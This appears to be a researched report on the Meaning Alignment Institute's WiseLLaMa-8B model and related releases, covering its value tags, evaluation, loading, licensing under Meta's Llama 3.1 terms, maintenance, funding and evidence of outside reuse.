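The tags may affect what the model writes, because it writes each consideration before the text the tag encloses, and each new word depends on the words before it. A user can test this by stopping the model just after an opening tag, changing the consideration and letting it continue. If "feelings of being fully alive" and "signs that the user is in danger" lead to the same paragraph about extreme sports, the tag has no effect there. The test should cover many questions, since a single example could show either result by chance.

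MAI recruited 78 people from a crowd-work platform to judge the model's answers to questions it had not seen in training. It wanted to know whether the model's values were legible, likable and helpful for predicting what the model would do. MAI says the results suggest they were all three, and that participants found the answers more interesting and novel. It also describes the model as less prone to lecture, and as helpful without being lenient towards harmful requests.

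MAI calls these findings "by no means conclusive evidence" that the model has integrity, by which it means acting consistently on clear values. This caution is right, because people can judge whether a stated value is clear and appealing but can't tell from an answer whether that value guided the model. A novel answer can also be bad advice. Showing some participants the same answers with the tags removed or swapped would help separate the effect of the tags from that of the writing.

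In February 2026, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character* still called verifying integrity an open research question that behavioural tests can only partly answer. It suggests checking whether a model applies its values consistently in new situations and keeps its reasoning coherent under adversarial pressure. Both checks are worth running before offering WiseLLaMa to the public, especially on harmful questions, because MAI trained the model to engage with such questions where other chatbots would refuse, and the model card gives no safety scores.

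### Loading the model

The sample code on the model card loads the repository "meaningalignment/wisellama-8b", but the page is named "meaningalignment/wise-llama". If the sample fails, users can try the page's name instead. None of the providers listed on Hugging Face hosts the model, so users have to run it themselves. The weights alone take up about 16 gigabytes of memory at the usual 16 bits per parameter.

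The sample also caps the question and answer together at 200 tokens, which will cut many replies short, especially since the tags count toward the limit. It passes the question to the model as plain text, without the markers that Llama's Instruct format uses to show where the user's turn begins and ends. Applying the tokenizer's chat template, if the repository includes one, will add them.

The sample keeps the value tags in the output. The tags use special tokens, and skipping those with the library's option could leave the situation and consideration behind as stray text. It is safer to keep everything and strip out the complete tags afterwards.

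### The wise-ai repository

The Meaning Alignment Institute (MAI) has a separate repository called wise-ai, which involves no training. Its "wise-ai battle" command compares two ways of responding to a set of moral situations and automatically judges which response is wiser. The repository also contains what MAI calls a toy prototype, a chain of prompts that has GPT-4 identify the moral considerations in a situation, decide whether its current policies address them, and update the policies if necessary before it answers. MAI says this produces a "significantly wiser chatbot", and that GPT-4 without the chain understood moral situations well but generally did not respond to them appropriately. It gives no figures for either finding. The comparison tool could be a quick way to compare WiseLLaMa with the original Llama model, once someone has replaced any calls to GPT-4, but an automatic judge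 may reward answers that sound like MAI's idea of wisdom. MAI also mentions a less circular test, suggested by the researcher Joel Lehman, in which characters in the video game *The Sims* consult the wise AI to see whether their lives go better.

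## Licences, upkeep and use by others

MAI's announcements are vague about what others may do with these releases. The only licence that clearly applies to any of them is Meta's, which covers the Llama model underneath WiseLLaMa-8B but not what MAI added.

Copyright normally belongs to whoever made a work, from the moment they made it. Other people can read files on a public website, but they generally need permission to alter them, republish them or put them in a product. A licence gives that permission to everybody in advance.

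| Release | Licence | Where the terms appear | What they permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral graph export and participant data | None named | OpenAI's grant terms called for an open-source licence | Probably reuse of the graph, once MAI confirms the licence |
| Moral graph explorer | None named | The same grant terms | Browsing, and probably reuse of its code |
| Interview chatbot code | None named | The same grant terms | Probably reuse and modification |
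| Dataset-generation code | None named | No terms on the model card | Unclear beyond reading it |
| Training datasets | None named | No terms on the model card | Unclear beyond reading them |
| WiseLLaMa-8B | Llama 3.1 Community License for Meta's part, none named for MAI's | Meta's model page | Use, modification and sharing of Meta's part, with conditions |
| wise-ai repository | None named | No terms in MAI's description | Unclear beyond reading it |

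MAI's repositories may contain their own licence files, usually named LICENSE. These are the first thing to look for, because they would set the terms of use for whatever they cover.

### The interview code and the graph

The best evidence about the licensing of the 2023 material is the OpenAI grant that funded it, which required open-sourcing "any code or other intellectual property developed for the project". That wording is broad enough to include the interview code and the explorer, and arguably the graph. But OpenAI did not specify a licence, and open-source licences differ. A permissive licence such as MIT lets a company use the code in a closed product as long as it keeps the copyright notice, while a "copyleft" licence such as the GPL requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release its source code.

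The requirement was also between OpenAI and MAI, so it shows what MAI agreed to do but doesn't give anyone else permission. In a talk on its forum, OpenAI said it had "open sourced the code" from the programme, so it presumably thought the teams had met the condition. In January 2025, OpenAI's collection of that code had a README file but no licence file at its top level, though the folder with MAI's project may have one.

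In its October 2023 report, the Meaning Alignment Institute called the participant data "open" without naming a licence. Open-source licences are written for software and fit data poorly, so data publishers often choose a Creative Commons licence. GPT-4 wrote the values cards from what participants told it, so it is unclear who, if anyone, owns the copyright in the cards' wording. A copyright licence would not address the privacy risks of republishing chat text.

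### What Meta's licence requires of WiseLLaMa

The full Llama 3.1 Community License appears in Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, the company's model page on Hugging Face. It gives users a free, worldwide right to use, copy, change and distribute the model. Anyone who distributes a model built on Llama 3.1 must:

- include a copy of the licence and a "Notice" file with Meta's copyright line;
- display "Built with Llama" prominently on a related website, interface, blog post or documentation;
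- begin the new model's name with "Llama";
- follow Meta's acceptable use policy.

A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024 needs separate permission from Meta.

WiseLLaMa-8B does not meet the naming rule, because its name begins with "Wise". The model card includes neither a copy of the licence nor the words "Built with Llama", although MAI may have put them elsewhere. Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks its terms, and they must then delete the model, but this seems unlikely for a small research model. Still, anyone who publishes a modified WiseLLaMa should add the missing notices and choose a name such as "Llama-Wise".

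Meta's acceptable use policy matters more than usual for WiseLLaMa because MAI trained the model to engage with harmful and emotionally heavy questions. The policy forbids using Llama to promote self-harm or to practise medicine without a licence. It also requires developers to tell users about known dangers. MAI has said the model sometimes infers too much from a user's first message, and a public service that used it to help people in distress would probably have to disclose this.

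Meta's permission doesn't cover the changes the Meaning Alignment Institute (MAI) made to Llama to produce WiseLLaMa. As between Meta and a developer, the developer owns such changes, so permission to use them has to come from MAI. MAI asks for a citation from people who use the model "in your research or application", which is a fairly strong sign that it welcomes both uses. It does not mention selling the model or distributing altered copies.

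In his funding request, Klingefjord promised an "open-sourced" model. The European Open Source AI Index, a comparison of how open AI models are, notes that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, does not recognise Meta's licence. "Open-weight" is a better description of WiseLLaMa, since people can download and modify it under Meta's restrictions.

The terms for the training datasets depend partly on which language model wrote the conversations, and the model card doesn't name it. Some AI companies forbid customers from training competing models on their systems' output. If MAI used a Llama model, Meta's naming rule would also apply to any model that someone else trained on the conversations and released.

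A missing licence can be enough to rule out a dataset. According to The Decoder, the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text for training language models, omits sources with unclear licensing and avoids text written by models trained on unlicensed data. By that standard, WiseLLaMa's conversations might be excluded even if MAI added a licence. The human graph is more likely to qualify, but GPT-4 helped write its cards, which could also count against it.

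### Upkeep since release

OpenAI's collection, last changed on 5 March 2024, had no open issues (unresolved public reports of problems from users) in January 2025. This is more likely because few people were trying to run the code than because it works well. MAI's own repositories may be more recent, so comparing the dates of the two copies would help an adopter choose between them.

The explorer and the WiseLLaMa demo depend on MAI to keep them running, and it is unclear whether either still works. Anyone who needs the graph for a long project would be safer with a saved copy of the data export, because the explorer could disappear without notice. Hugging Face hosts the model separately, and MAI's page there was still online in June 2026.

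MAI itself is still active but has moved on to other questions. The Meaning Alignment Institute's newsletter archive shows the change:

| Date | Subject |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2024 | *Model Integrity*, the essay that introduced WiseLLaMa |
| 21 June 2025 | Market intermediaries, a proposed economic mechanism for a world with AI as capable as people |
| 31 July 2025 | Full-stack alignment, a research programme on aligning AI together with the institutions that use it |
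| 14 August 2025 | A call for people to test a social app for research on market intermediaries |
| 8 February 2026 | Model integrity and the new constitution for Claude, Anthropic's model |

MAI's summaries of the four later posts mention neither a new moral graph nor an update to WiseLLaMa, though the market work grows out of the same theory of values. MAI had earlier proposed a "meaning market" on its projects page, which would match people with goods or with one another according to what they find meaningful, and wanted to test it with about 300 people. Users of the 2023 code can therefore expect MAI to be interested in the ideas but perhaps not in fixing bugs.

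### What the funding request promised

In a request on Manifund, Klingefjord proposed a four-to-six-month project to produce a model, a "wisdom alignment dataset" and an academic paper, with crowd workers evaluating the model. MAI delivered everything except the paper.

The project also seems to have taken longer than planned. The request describes an unfinished paper on what makes a good alignment target, which closely matches the one Klingefjord and colleagues published in March 2024. WiseLLaMa came out more than eight months after that paper, although MAI may have started late while it looked for money.

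Manifund's donors gave only $5,550, of which $5,000 came from Ryan Lowe and $500 from Ivan Vendrov, both listed in the request as advisers to the project. Klingefjord's final report contains only a note that other sources had completed the funding and a pointer to the newsletter. *Model Integrity* gives a much fuller account of how the project went and openly describes the faults in the data.

MAI has not published the larger, global moral graph it planned in 2023. Its projects page later listed the synthetic graph as funded and in progress, but the data it released with WiseLLaMa was a set of synthetic conversations. The 2023 graph therefore seems to be the only public one MAI built from interviews with people.

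Klingefjord warned in the request that a graph might need to be bigger than MAI expected before it improved on existing methods. MAI has not tested this with human data.

### Who else has used the releases

No public example from 2025 or 2026 has come to light of an outside team running the interview code with new participants or analysing the exported data. Such work would be the strongest evidence of outside use.

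OpenAI was the most likely outside user. In January 2024 it planned pilots that would use the grant teams' prototypes to steer its own models. In the public consultation it later ran, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), people ranked four possible answers to a question and explained their choices. OpenAI used the results to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Like MAI's method, the consultation asked people for their reasons, but OpenAI mentions neither values cards nor a moral graph.

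The consultation drew on about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who each reviewed between five and 20 questions, whereas MAI drew on 500 Americans, who each considered one scenario. About a month after its release, the consultation's dataset had 2,450 downloads on OpenAI's Hugging Face page, though a new dataset from a famous company would attract attention whatever its quality.

MAI has looked for outside partners. Its projects page mentions a proposal for a moral graph on housing policy in San Francisco and discussions with groups interested in using the method for peacebuilding. The page listed this work as unfunded. Housing would have been a hard test because MAI advises against using its process where one group must lose, and many homeowners and renters believe they are in that situation.

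There is no sign that another developer has trained a model on MAI's datasets. A model's Hugging Face page lists other models whose developers declare them to be based on it, and WiseLLaMa's page listed none in November 2025. But developers don't always declare this, and the page wouldn't list a model trained on the same data that wasn't based on WiseLLaMa.

The same page showed four downloads in the previous month. Download counts are weak evidence of use, because one person can produce several downloads by running a script on different machines, while someone who saved the model in December 2024 and has used it every day since would not be counted. The figure also covers a single month almost a year after release, when most of the initial interest would have passed. Such a low count does make it unlikely that many people were newly trying WiseLLaMa at the time.

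Citations are easier to find, but the main one is in a paper that MAI staff wrote with many outside co-authors. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) presents Moral Graph Elicitation as an example of a "thick" model of value, meaning one that records more than people's preferences. It credits the method with filtering out ideological slogans and producing values that are robust to distortion, but these claims rest on the 2024 paper, with no new evidence. The outside co-authors' involvement suggests that other researchers find the idea worth developing, but it doesn't show that they have tried the method.

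An outsider who had not used the data responded to MAI's essay *Model Integrity* in a forum post of the same title. The post praises the moral graph and compares it with cultural evolution, the process by which societies gradually accumulate useful practices.

Searching for "moral graph" also turns up unrelated work. *Choice Vectors* (Watson, 2025) proposes a "moral graph" method as part of a system for adapting a model to one person's preferences. The method draws on earlier research by the same group and has no evident link to MAI. IEAI (2026) describes a talk by Youngsam Chun on "MORAL-GRAPH", which places moral judgements along axes such as care and harm. Chun's method starts from a theory of moral prototypes and does not appear to use MAI's cards or code.

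People may still have reused the releases without leaving an easily found public record. A company could test the interview code and never publish the results, and a student could analyse the graph for a thesis that few people see. MAI's name changes make such work harder to find, since someone who used the 2023 code might call it Democratic Fine-Tuning and never mention Moral Graph Elicitation. The unclear licences may also discourage people from publishing what they build. MAI is probably the best place to ask about reuse, because anyone who wanted to settle the licence before publishing would have had to write to it.
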